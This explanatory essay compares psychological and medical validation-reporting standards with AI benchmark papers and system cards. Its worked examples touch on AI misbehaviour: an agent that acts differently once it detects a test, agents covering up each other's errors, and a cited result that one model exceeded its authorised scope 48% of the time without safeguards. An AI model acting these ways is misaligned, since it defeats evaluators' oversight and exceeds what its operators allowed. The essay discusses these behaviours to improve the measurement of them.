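# Reporting standards for validation evidence in psychological and predictive testing, and how AI evaluation reports compare

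## What validation evidence is and who sets the rules for reporting it

Validation evidence is evidence that test scores mean what people take them to mean, or predict what people use them to predict. Employers rely on it when they use questionnaires to hire, schools when they place pupils in classes, courts and clinics when they estimate someone's risk of violence, and doctors when they estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. In each field, a professional society or a group of researchers has set out what a report of this evidence must contain, so that outside readers can judge how far to trust the scores.

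People who build AI systems also publish test scores. Some appear in papers that introduce a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems), and others in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release. Both are AI evaluation reports. Their readers have to judge whether a score from one setting supports a conclusion about another, much as an employer does with questionnaire scores. Psychologists have been writing rules for this problem since the 1950s.

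### A hiring test and its parts

Suppose a telephone help desk company wants staff who work well together. It asks every applicant to rate 40 statements, such as "I share credit for good work", and adds up the ratings. The questionnaire is the test. Cooperativeness, the characteristic the company hopes to measure, is the construct. Nobody can observe cooperativeness directly, so whoever writes the test has to define it first.

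The company also wants to use the score to forecast how applicants will behave on the job, which makes the score a predictor. The outcome it forecasts is the criterion, here the teamwork rating each new employee's supervisor gives after six months. Validation means gathering evidence that the scores support this interpretation for this use.

The criterion has to come from a separate measurement. If the company gave the questionnaire again after six months and the two sets of scores agreed, it would have evidence of reliability, which is how consistent scores are across repetitions, items, occasions or scorers. That agreement would not show how anyone behaves at work.

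The company can usually run the study in one of two ways. In a predictive design, it tests applicants now and collects the supervisors' ratings later. In a concurrent design, it tests current employees and collects their ratings in the same week. The concurrent design is quicker, but current employees have less reason than applicants to exaggerate their strengths on a questionnaire. They have also already been through hiring, so their scores probably vary less than applicants' scores would. This reduced variation, called range restriction, usually lowers the correlation between test and criterion.

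### Interpretations, not tests

The main reference on validation evidence is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, and anyone can download it from the organisations' *Open Access files* page. The *Standards* defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. It calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

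People can use a single test score to support several claims, some of which may be true while others are false. A school that uses a mathematics test to place pupils is claiming that a pupil with a given score will benefit from a given kind of teaching. If the school uses the same test to award diplomas, it is claiming that the pupil has mastered the curriculum. A university that admits students on the score is claiming that they will probably cope with university work. Evidence for any one of these claims does not show whether the other two are true.

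AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a school district that tests young children for kindergarten readiness and turns away those with low scores. If children with higher scores perform better on kindergarten tasks, that supports reading the score as a sign of readiness. It doesn't support a further claim that screening does the most good for the children, because the low scorers might be the ones who would gain most from attending. To support that claim, the district would need to show that children below the cut-off do better with some other arrangement. The test's developer is responsible for the claim about readiness and the district for the policy.

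To see what evidence a use calls for, the three organisations recommend breaking the interpretation into separate propositions. For the help desk these might run as follows:

- cooperative behaviour matters in the job;
- the 40 statements cover what the company means by cooperativeness;
- the total does not depend much on which statements happened to go in;
- reading skill and the wish to look good do not move the scores much;
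- the supervisors' ratings are themselves a sound measure of teamwork;
- people with high scores go on to get better ratings.

A study that correlates scores with ratings covers only the last of these. AERA, APA and NCME hold that, for hiring tests in particular, a strong relationship between predictor and criterion is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test. The criterion may mean little, the questions may not suit all the applicants, or the evidence may support using the test for one group of people but not another.

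Two common failures are construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as the help desk's questionnaire would if every statement concerned politeness and none concerned helping a colleague on a busy day. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. For example, an applicant who reads the language poorly may look uncooperative. The three organisations treat both as sources of rival hypotheses, which are other explanations of the scores that a validation study should try to rule out. They also concede that nearly every test leaves out something that some users want and includes something that others think does not belong.

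AERA, APA and NCME set no fixed threshold for how much validation evidence is enough. They ask for a professional judgement that the preponderance of the evidence supports the interpretation, with the amount and quality required depending on the stakes. They prefer a few solid findings to many doubtful ones. This approach is sensible but leaves a lot to individual discretion, and readers can check the judgement only if the report lays out what it was based on.

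The Standards also divide responsibility for validation between test developers and users. A developer must supply evidence for the uses it intends, and a user who wants to interpret the scores in some other way must support that interpretation. Someone who draws a conclusion from a published AI benchmark score that the benchmark's makers never offered is in a similar position, although the 2014 edition deals with tests of people and places no obligation on that person.

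### Five sources of evidence

Older writing on testing spoke of content validity, predictive validity and so on, as though there were several kinds of validity and a test might have some and lack others. AERA, APA and NCME have dropped that vocabulary. They treat validity as a single thing to which different types of evidence contribute, and they sort the evidence by where it comes from:

- Test content: experts compare the questions, their wording and the scoring with the definition of the construct, and look for gaps and irrelevant material.
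- Response processes: researchers study how people arrive at their answers, and how judges arrive at their marks, by means such as interviews, response times or successive drafts.
- Internal structure: statisticians check whether the items relate to one another in the way the definition implies, for instance as one dimension or as several distinct ones.
- Relations to other variables: researchers compare the scores with other tests of the same construct, with tests of different constructs, and with the criterion.
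- Consequences of testing: evaluators ask whether the benefits that people claim for the test actually arrive, and whether any harm traces back to a flaw in what it measures.

No test needs all five kinds of evidence in every setting. A company that claims only that its questionnaire predicts supervisors' ratings doesn't need to show that the statements sample a defined body of content. If the company claims that the questionnaire predicts the ratings *because* it samples the behaviour the job requires, it needs both kinds of evidence.

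Consequences fit awkwardly on this list. AERA, APA and NCME count a bad consequence against validity only when someone can trace it to a defect in the measurement. For example, a hiring test might lead a company to hire members of one group at a lower rate than another. If the groups differ in a skill that the job requires, and the test measures only that skill, the difference in hiring does not by itself undermine the interpretation of the scores. If the difference arises because the test requires sophisticated reading and the job needs very little, the interpretation fails, even if scores correlate with performance. Other harms have nothing to do with measurement. A personality test might predict performance well and still put off applicants who find it intrusive. An employer could reasonably abandon the test for that reason, but the three organisations would treat this as a decision about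 use, not validity.

Relations to other variables include several comparisons. If the questionnaire agrees with another measure of cooperativeness, such as colleagues' descriptions, that is convergent evidence. If it agrees less closely with a measure of something else, such as verbal ability, that is discriminant evidence. When people ask whether a test "works", most mean the comparison with the criterion.

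A company does not always have to make that last comparison itself. Correlations between the same kind of test and the same kind of criterion vary a good deal from study to study. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have shown that in some domains much of this variation comes from chance in small samples, differences in the range of scores and unreliable criteria. Before these meta-analyses, psychologists had concluded from the variation that every employer needed its own study. AERA, APA and NCME now think that a small local study may add little, and could even mislead, when there is a lot of pooled evidence from similar situations. Local evidence counts for more when the new situation differs markedly from those already studied.

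### The Standards and the Principles

The *Standards* began as two separate documents. APA published technical recommendations for psychological tests in 1954, and AERA and the body that later became NCME published their own for achievement tests in 1955 (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*). The three organizations have worked together since 1966. Their first joint edition had 40 pages and 148 standards, and the 2014 edition has 230 pages and 240 standards.

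Early editions of the book graded each standard by importance, with labels such as "essential" and "desirable". Recent editions no longer do this, so a reader who finds that a report meets some standards and misses others has no official ranking of the gaps.

For the 2014 edition, the sponsors' management committee gathered comments on the 1999 edition and appointed a joint committee of scholars, which convened in 2009 and drafted the text. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, each organisation's governing body then formally approved the result as best practice for its members. The same page calls the book the "gold standard" in testing guidance. That is the sponsors' view of their own work, but Zahner and colleagues note that court cases and policy documents cite the book widely. The book, which is not a statute, covers tests in schools, clinics and workplaces as well as examinations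 for professional licences.

Its 2014 drafters also had to deal with a conflict that readers of AI reports will recognise. Some test publishers kept their algorithms private, such as those that score essays automatically, but test users needed to evaluate them. NCME lists this among the revision's main technology issues.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work, publishes a second, narrower book for hiring. The fifth edition of its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) covers the methods employers use to choose people for jobs, including the help desk's questionnaire. A revision committee spent three years bringing the text into line with the 2014 *Standards*, so the two should not conflict on anything important. The committee also took comments from SIOP and APA and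 had lawyers review the text thoroughly. In August 2018 APA's Council of Representatives approved the *Principles* as an authoritative guideline for employee selection testing and as an official statement of the association.

Both books set out how to do a validation study, when its results justify using a test, and what the people responsible must write down.

### Two checklists for reports

The other two documents are reporting guidelines, which list what a study report must state but don't set the rules for conducting the study. Both deal with prediction, so they cover only one part of the five sources of evidence, the relation between a predictor and a criterion.

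*Reporting guidance for violence risk assessment predictive validity studies* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2015) presents the RAGEE Statement (Risk Assessment Guidelines for the Evaluation of Efficacy), which applies to studies of how well a risk assessment forecasts violent behaviour. Many reporting guidelines already existed for studies of prognosis and diagnosis, but most were designed for biological measurements and outcomes, which raise different questions from a clinician's rating and a later assault. Of the four documents, RAGEE is probably the closest in subject to the evaluation of AI behaviour, since the outcome is an agent's action, which is often rare and often unobserved.

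TRIPOD, short for Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis, comes from medicine. A multivariable prediction model combines several facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, into a probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) wrote the first version, in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, because reviews had repeatedly found that studies of these models were badly reported. For example, one review of 39 reports on models for type 2 diabetes found that researchers often described poorly which predictors they had examined and how they had handled missing data.

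The 2015 checklist was written on the assumption that most models would be regressions, which researchers can report as an equation. A machine learning model may yield no simple equation, and sometimes even the predictors it uses are unclear. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) therefore issued a new checklist for both kinds of model in *TRIPOD+AI statement* and told researchers to stop using the 2015 one.

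The "+AI" in TRIPOD+AI refers to using AI to predict patients' outcomes, not to testing how an AI system behaves. A later offshoot, TRIPOD-LLM, deals with large language models in health care. None of the four documents was written for cases where AI systems are the test takers, so applying them to AI evaluation reports means arguing by analogy, and some of their items will fit better than others.

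Unlike the *Standards* and the *Principles*, neither checklist has a professional association's formal approval. RAGEE's authority comes from a journal article and the endorsement of the experts who helped make it. TRIPOD has had more help from journals. Editors from four journals, including the *BMJ*, took part in the original project, and eleven journals agreed to publish the 2015 statement. Collins and colleagues also asked researchers to submit a completed checklist with each manuscript, though researchers have a mixed record of following such checklists.

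### How experts voted the checklists into being

All three checklists, counting both versions of TRIPOD, were developed through the same general procedure. A small group gathers every item that anyone has proposed, a larger panel rates the items, and the group keeps those with enough support. RAGEE and TRIPOD+AI used a Delphi process for the ratings, in which experts rate each item separately, see the group's results, and rate again. This lets opinions converge without the most outspoken expert deciding the outcome.

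| Checklist | Starting material | Who rated the items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD, Collins and colleagues (2015) | 129 possible items, merged into 76 | A survey of about two dozen experts, then a three-day meeting | 22 items, or 37 with sub-items |
| RAGEE, Singh and colleagues (2015) | Unique items from 279 existing guidelines | 37 experts in four rounds | 50 items |
| TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues (2024) | 65 candidate items | 170 people in the first round, 200 in the second, then a consensus meeting | 27 items, or 52 with sub-items |

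To develop RAGEE, Singh and colleagues searched eight databases for guidelines from before September 2012, extracted the unique items and reworded them to suit risk assessment. A panel of experts from several disciplines and countries then finalized the checklist over four rounds.

Collins and colleagues documented the development of TRIPOD+AI in much more detail, so readers can see where judgement came in. Participants rated each item as one the checklist could omit, or as possible, desirable or essential to include. Items that at least 70% of them rated desirable or essential moved on to the next round. The steering group dropped, merged or reworded the rest, and 59 items went into round two. At the consensus meeting in July 2022, participants discussed and voted on 17 of the items, most of them new or reworded. One of the 17, on whether patients and the public had any part in the study,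 had reached only 69% in the second round. The steering group kept it for discussion anyway, and it is now item 19.

That is a reasonable way to treat a near miss, and the researchers disclosed it. They also disclosed that they had departed from their published protocol by meeting with nine members of a patient and public group, and that they revised the draft as a result. Still, the near miss shows that a threshold in these exercises is partly a convention. The make-up of the panel matters too. Of the 200 people in the second round, 123 came from Europe, including 70 from the United Kingdom, and one came from Africa. Three identified themselves as patient representatives. Members of the steering group could also vote, including two who had drafted the original list.

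A more basic limit applies to RAGEE and to both versions of TRIPOD. Their expert votes show what experts consider important to report, but it would take a different kind of research to show whether reporting an item helps readers catch bad studies. Singh and colleagues report that their panel found the checklist highly satisfactory, but the same panel chose the items. Separate groups in medicine and forensic psychology arrived at lists with a lot in common, which gives the lists some support, but less than it seems to, because the groups borrowed from many of the same earlier guidelines.

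### Reporting well and doing well

A completed checklist can prove different things depending on whether its rules govern how a study is reported or how it is conducted. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for appraising quality. To appraise quality, they refer readers to PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool with questions for judging whether a study's design or analysis distorts its result.

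Researchers can satisfy some of the checklist's items by reporting that they did not do something. They must say where others can find the study protocol or state that they did not prepare one, and they must give the study's registration number or state that they did not register it. The *Standards*, published by AERA, APA and NCME, instead make sufficient validity evidence a necessary condition for the justifiable use of a test. A company that openly reports having no validity evidence for its questionnaire is therefore still not justified in using it to hire.

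The checklists are not necessarily weaker rules. A reader can establish within an hour or so whether a report mentions a protocol, but two competent psychologists may disagree about whether the evidence for an interpretation is sufficient. The checklists are therefore a more reliable basis for comparing reports across fields, although a reader learns less from them about whether the study was any good.

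The two traditions now share much the same central idea of validation. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and psychologists object to "the validity of the test" for nearly the same reason. A model that performs well in one hospital may do badly in another, just as a questionnaire that helps in hiring may be useless for promotion. The vocabulary differs, however. In machine learning, "validation data" can mean the data for tuning a model or the data for measuring its performance, and these need to be separate. TRIPOD+AI avoids the confusion by using "evaluation" where psychologists would say "validation".

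### The revision of the Standards

The sponsors of the 2014 edition are now replacing it. NCME surveyed its members early in 2023. That June, *Comments Being Accepted for the 2014 Edition of the Standards* (Ellis, 2023), a notice on SIOP's website, invited comments on the existing text until mid-August. Members of the sponsoring organisations then made nearly 200 nominations for the new joint committee. In June 2024 the three sponsors announced the committee's sixteen members in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The co-chairs are Ye Tong of the National Board of Medical Examiners and Andres De Los Reyes of the University of Maryland.

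Zahner and colleagues published the results of the members' survey in January 2025. AI was the most commonly proposed major new topic, with 24 comments. Respondents wanted guidance on AI that writes test questions, supervises online exams and scores written answers, and they warned against putting efficiency ahead of validity. These requests and warnings concern AI as a tool for testing people. The survey is weak evidence of what the profession wants. NCME wrote to about 1,700 addresses and got 69 usable replies, a rate of 4%, and the researchers say the answers did not capture the diversity of the membership.

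AERA and NCME presented the committee's proposals to members in three joint sessions at their annual meetings in the spring of 2026. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) programme lists the first session, on the foundations chapters, which include validity, for 10 April. The second session covered major changes to the operations chapters, including the one on documentation for tests, and the third covered the applications chapters, including workplace testing. The published descriptions do not specify the changes.

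In June, NCME's president told members that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall (*President's Message*, June 2026). By August, a new committee was planning a webinar on international perspectives on the revised text (*President's Message*, August 2026). NCME had also set up a task force on responsible AI, whose aims include helping people in AI and data science understand the principles of measurement.

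The draft does not seem to have appeared on that schedule. In mid-October, APA's comment portal, which had collected comments on the old edition in 2023, listed only one open call, for a resolution on child maltreatment. In mid-November, NCME's home page had no request for comments on a draft either. A call could have gone out another way, such as by email to members, so this is fairly good evidence of a delay but not proof. The last revision took about five years from the committee's first meeting to publication. At the same pace, the new edition would arrive around 2029. Until it does, the 2014 edition still applies.

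## Stating what a score means and what it is for

Nobody can judge the evidence for a test without knowing what conclusion it is meant to support. The validity chapter of the 2014 *Standards* therefore opens with Standard 1.0, which is that test providers should state each intended interpretation of the scores for a specified use and give evidence for each one. Standards 1.1 to 1.7 cover the statement itself, and Standards 1.11 to 1.15 cover evidence from inside the test, such as its content and the way people arrive at their answers.

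### What the developer states and what the user must justify

Under Standard 1.1, the developer describes the construct, the population the test is for, and how people should interpret and use the scores. The publisher of the help desk's questionnaire might write that the total reflects how readily an adult shares work and credit with colleagues, and that employers can use it alongside an interview to choose among applicants for telephone support jobs. Readers can then dispute those specific claims, and an employer who wants to use the questionnaire for promotions can see that the publisher didn't intend that use.

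Under Standard 1.2, the developer also provides a rationale for the interpretation. It sets out the propositions on which the interpretation depends and summarises the theory and evidence for them, giving due weight to contrary findings.

Standard 1.3 covers interpretations that the developer does not endorse. If nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation of the scores, or if the evidence contradicts it, the developer should say so clearly and strongly caution users.

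A publisher who says that the questionnaire will reduce training costs also has to give the basis for expecting that result (Standard 1.5). Under Standard 1.6, anyone who recommends a test on the grounds that testing itself will do some good, apart from any information in the scores, should explain why and supply arguments and evidence. A benchmark paper that promises to steer research towards safer systems makes this second kind of claim.

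Standard 1.7 applies only to developers who claim that practice and coaching have essentially no effect on scores. It requires them to document how much scores change with practice. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to coaching is training on similar tasks, which can raise a score even if the developer never saw the test items.

Standard 1.4 requires users to justify any new interpretation of their own. In AI evaluation, the test's developer and user are often the same. A company that designs a test, runs it on its own model and publishes the result in a system card is both, so by analogy it would have to give readers everything in this list.

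### Tying the test to the work

Standards 1.11 to 1.15 each apply only to some interpretations. Under Standard 1.11, if the interpretation rests on the test's content, the developer should describe and justify how they specified and produced that content. In hiring, the usual starting point is what SIOP's *Principles* call an analysis of work, which is a study of the tasks people do, the setting they do them in, and the knowledge, skills and other characteristics the work requires. It shows what a selection test should measure. It also shows what would count as doing the job well, which the employer needs for the criterion.

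At the help desk, an analyst might listen to calls and interview staff. Suppose they find that teamwork there mostly means leaving complete notes when a call passes to the next shift, posting solutions where colleagues can find them, and covering for others during an outage. The analyst can then compare the 40 statements with that list. If none of them concerns handovers, the comparison will show the gap, which someone reading only the statements would probably miss. SIOP allows a less detailed analysis when the employer already has good information about the work.

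Standard 1.12 applies when the interpretation assumes something about how people reach their answers. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a mathematical reasoning test, whose developer should find out whether test takers reason about the problems or just apply a standard procedure that happens to fit them. The standard also covers scorers, which matters for AI evaluations in which another language model marks the answers.

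The remaining three standards in this group concern how the parts of a test relate. A developer who treats a score as a measure of one characteristic should show that the items fit that interpretation, for example with a factor analysis (Standard 1.13). A developer who combines several scores into one should explain the combination, and one who reports subscores should show that they are distinct and reliable (Standard 1.14). A developer who invites readers to draw conclusions from single items should support those conclusions separately, and should warn readers against drawing them if they are likely to do so anyway (Standard 1.15). This last standard is probably relevant to an AI developer who prints one striking transcript from a test of 500.

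### A claim about cooperation, taken apart

Suppose the help desk company is considering an AI agent that would work with its staff and other firms' agents. The agent's developer reports that it scored 92 out of 100 in a game where four agents draw points from a shared pool over 20 rounds. Whatever they leave grows by a fixed percentage, but the pool collapses if they take too much. The score is the percentage of rounds, over many games, in which the agent took no more than its sustainable share. The developer concludes that the agent will cooperate in deployment.

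That conclusion depends on at least seven propositions.

| Proposition | Evidence it needs | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperation" means something definite, and matters in this job | A written definition with its limits; an analysis of the work the agent will do | 1.1, 1.11 |
| The game covers the kinds of cooperation that arise in the job | Experts' mapping of the game's decisions onto situations at work, with the gaps listed | 1.11 |
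| The agent takes small shares out of regard for the other players' interests | Versions of the game with other numbers, wording and stories; a separate check that the agent understands the rules | 1.12 |
| The rounds and versions measure one characteristic | Correlations among them across many different agents | 1.13 |
| Training on similar games did not produce the score by itself | Scores before and after such training | 1.7 |
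| The score agrees with other measures of cooperation more than with measures of general ability | Results for the same agents on both kinds of test | 1.16 |
| Agents with higher scores cooperate more at work | A separate record of their behaviour in deployment | 1.17 |

A score of 92 is compatible with all of these, which is presumably why the conclusion sounds reasonable, but it establishes none of them. Three of the rows also require results from many agents, which a report on a single model could not supply, however thorough it was. The report would have to take that evidence from a study of the game itself.

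The game underrepresents the construct because it tests only restraint over a shared resource. An agent could show perfect restraint and still leave useless handover notes or hide its own mistakes from the next shift. The definition also has to specify whom the agent should cooperate with, because two agents that cover up each other's errors are cooperating in a way the company would not want.

Construct-irrelevant variance can push the score in either direction. An agent that overestimates how fast the pool grows will take too much and look selfish. An agent that recognises the game from economics textbooks, or works out that someone is testing it, may play the approved strategy even if it would act differently elsewhere. The required answer format could also affect the score if the scoring program counts a badly formatted move as a failure.

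BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, seems to have this problem. A model reads a short passage, for instance that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A model can get this wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on BBQ and dozens of other benchmarks. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, and a reader who takes an improved score as a sign of less bias may be looking mainly at better reasoning.

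### What benchmark papers state

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how papers that introduce language-model benchmarks handle these questions. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 articles. The language model GPT-4o mini cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed them by hand to 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the paper's claims.

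| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the thing measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| At least some items drawn at random from a defined set of possible tasks | 17.1% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

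The share of papers that define their subject is higher than complaints about AI benchmarks might suggest, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. So only about four in ten papers defined their subject in a way that most people in the field would accept. Contested definitions were especially common in alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". A contested definition does not breach Standard 1.1, which requires a clear description rather than consensus. However, the standard also requires a statement of the intended use and population, which a definition does not provide.

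The 53.4% is probably too high. Bean and colleagues counted papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, and AERA, APA and NCME would probably not accept a suggestion as evidence. The coding was also somewhat rough. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect, so small differences between percentages mean little. The review excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it covers the conference literature up to 2024 and provides no direct evidence about system cards.

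The team turned its findings into eight recommendations with a checklist, and tried them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. GSM8K does fairly well. Its makers described the problems and the "informal reasoning" they wanted to probe, wrote the items from scratch, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not count as failures of reasoning. But they also attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, without measuring how much each contributed. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that its validity becomes unclear when people interpret scores as measuring logical reasoning. This conclusion closely follows the *Standards* in judging the two interpretations of a score separately and finding support for the narrower one.

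Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, offer an explanation for the weak definitions. They argue that social scientists turn a loose background concept into an explicit, "systematized" one before building an instrument, while machine learning researchers appear to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. In the cooperation example, that would mean writing the pool game directly from the everyday word. The game would then become the definition by default, so nobody could say what it leaves out.

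### How much evidence a claim needs

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. For a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions is a modest step, because the two sets of problems share techniques. In their view, it is a much larger step to claim that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems reveal little about.

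To decide which evidence matters, they ask whether the claim concerns a construct or something directly measurable. They call anything directly measurable a "criterion", which is broader than psychologists' use of the word for the outcome a test is meant to predict. If the claim concerns exactly what the test measured, the evidence mainly has to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If it concerns a different measurable thing, the evidence must show that the test predicts that thing. If it concerns a construct, the evidence must show that the score has the structure the construct implies, agrees with other measures of the construct, and is distinct from measures of something else.

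Their main case is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three claims of increasing breadth:

- AI systems can accurately answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those three subjects;
- they can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields;
- they have general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialisation.

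GPQA offers reasonable support for the narrowest claim, because experts wrote the questions and experts do better on them than non-experts. But the choice of topics may be lopsided, and the GPQA paper does not compare the benchmark with other multiple-choice science tests. The broadest claim needs evidence about a construct, which an accuracy figure alone cannot provide. A benchmark that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so readers need not discard the score.

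Companies do make the larger claims. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, cites Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" and names GPQA as a benchmark that people often use to support such inflated claims. Under Standard 1.4, the company would have to justify the claim, as the user of somebody else's test. Claims about economic benefit, which fall under Standard 1.5, may be no better supported. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Meimandi and colleagues found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people use them to justify.

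Salaudeen and colleagues are less strict than the *Standards* on one point. They hold that if Olympiad scores reliably predicted scores in college linear algebra, people could use them to make that prediction even if nobody could define the "mathematical reasoning" behind them. In the *Standards*, AERA, APA and NCME ordinarily want more than a strong correlation for hiring tests.

The developer of the cooperative agent could make a purely predictive claim, dropping the word "cooperation" and showing only that agents with high scores in the pool game write more complete handover notes. That might be enough for one help desk with plenty of records. But the result would give little guidance about a different job, because nobody would know why the game predicted the notes. Most claims about how an AI system will behave in deployment extend well beyond the settings anyone has checked, and it is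 hard to make those claims without relying on a construct.

### Benchmarks that only compare models

Some benchmark authors could fairly answer that none of this applies to them. They fixed a set of tasks so that researchers could see which of two models does better, not to measure reasoning or cooperation. On those tasks, the better model is the one with the higher score.

Even this claim has conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three that are together sufficient for drawing conclusions about new items of the same kind: the test data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough items. Researchers can relax these conditions somewhat but can't ignore them.

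Results from ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, support the reply. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the dataset by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image tasks and found the order almost perfectly preserved. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better far more securely than claims about how good any of them is. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reviews the many complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers game them and that results transfer badly to the real world. But the book's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the strongest form of the reply, describing rankings as "the primary scientific export of machine learning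 benchmarks".

Results for language models are mixed, and they are worst where safety is at stake. Desai and colleagues ran their 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because the top models barely differed from the middling ones or because answer formatting distorted the results. Among the other 48, capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models similarly, almost regardless of subject. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched those on a knowledge benchmark as closely as those on another reasoning benchmark. The rankings may therefore show which model is more capable in general without showing which one reasons better.

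Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were near zero or negative, so a developer could look safer than a competitor on one refusal benchmark and less safe on another. An analysis of individual answers supported this finding. The researchers fitted statistical models that gave each AI system either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each, and used both to predict answers they had held back. Separate abilities improved the predictions slightly, but more for safety benchmarks with the same label (by 0.032) than for capability benchmarks with the same label (by 0.012), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

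Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as well as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak agreement as proof of bad construction, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. That caution is fair, but if "bias" does cover several things, a ranking on one bias benchmark is no guide to rankings on the others.

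Standard 1.3 also requires a developer who claims only a comparison on fixed tasks to consider how other people will probably read the scores, and to warn them about readings that nobody has checked. If a benchmark has "reasoning" or "safety" in its name, readers are likely to take the score as a measure of reasoning or safety. Such wider readings are already documented for established benchmarks such as GPQA. Where past experience points to a particular misuse, AERA, APA and NCME want a specific warning against it, so a general paragraph on limitations would not be enough.

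This takes little work. The makers of the pool game could write that the score compares how much restraint agents show in one game played with three other players, that nobody has tested whether it predicts behaviour at work, and that buyers should not use it to decide how much supervision an agent needs.

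## Describing who was tested and under what conditions

Suppose the help desk company tries its questionnaire on 120 current employees, who all volunteered and work the day shift at one site. The company has promised them that no manager will see their answers. The results may be sound for those 120 people, but the company wants to know about applicants, who have less experience and a job at stake. To judge how far the results apply to applicants, a reader needs a description of the people tested, which Standard 1.8 covers, and of the testing conditions, which Standard 1.10 covers.

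### The people in the sample

Under Standard 1.8, researchers describe their sample in as much detail as is practical and permissible. For hiring tests, AERA, APA and NCME suggest stating whether the test takers were applicants or current employees, how much experience and education they had, and the sample's gender and ethnic make-up. If the sample is meant to represent a larger population, researchers describe that population too. They also report anything that made the sample less representative, such as people volunteering or dropping out, as well as how much data is missing and how they dealt with it.

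SIOP's *Principles* also say that employers should choose a sample that lets them generalise to the hiring situation they care about, and should run the study in settings as close to actual use as is practical. The 120 volunteers would be a weak choice on both counts, although a company with no vacancies may have nobody else to test.

The two checklists require only a description of the participants and conditions. In RAGEE, Singh and colleagues ask researchers to report how they selected participants, who carried out the risk assessments, and what training and information those assessors had. An assessor who reads a brief file may well give a different rating from one who interviews the person for two hours. In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues ask for the source of the data and the reason for using it, the dates recruitment began and ended, the number and location of the clinics, and the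 eligibility criteria.

They also call for details of any treatment the patients received. Treatment can make a sound model look wrong, because a drug may prevent a heart attack that the model had correctly predicted was likely.

The nearest equivalent to treatment in AI is the safeguards that a developer puts around a model, such as filters that block certain actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, compares that model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. It is unclear from this wording whether GPT-6 Astra also ran without safeguards. If it ran with them, the comparison would show little about whether the model itself had improved.

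### One model, many runs

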